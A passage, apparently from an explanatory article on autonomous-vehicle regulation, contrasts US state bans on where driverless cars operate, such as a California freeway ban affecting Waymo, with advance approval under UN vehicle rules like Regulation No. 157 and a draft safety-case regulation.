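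States have more direct control over where driverless cars operate. California's freeway ban took effect before Waymo had a remedy, and it did not require proof of which component had failed. A regulator can impose such a ban based only on a pattern of incidents, but by then the cars have already driven among construction workers.

Europe, Japan and many other places require advance approval under UN vehicle regulations. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping. The manufacturer must show an approval authority that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and the car must record when the system is in control. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reports from vehicles in use. An authority working under such rules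 could ask for the encounter counts and causes missing from Waymo's public filings, but it would still have to decide how many wrongly passed school buses are acceptable.
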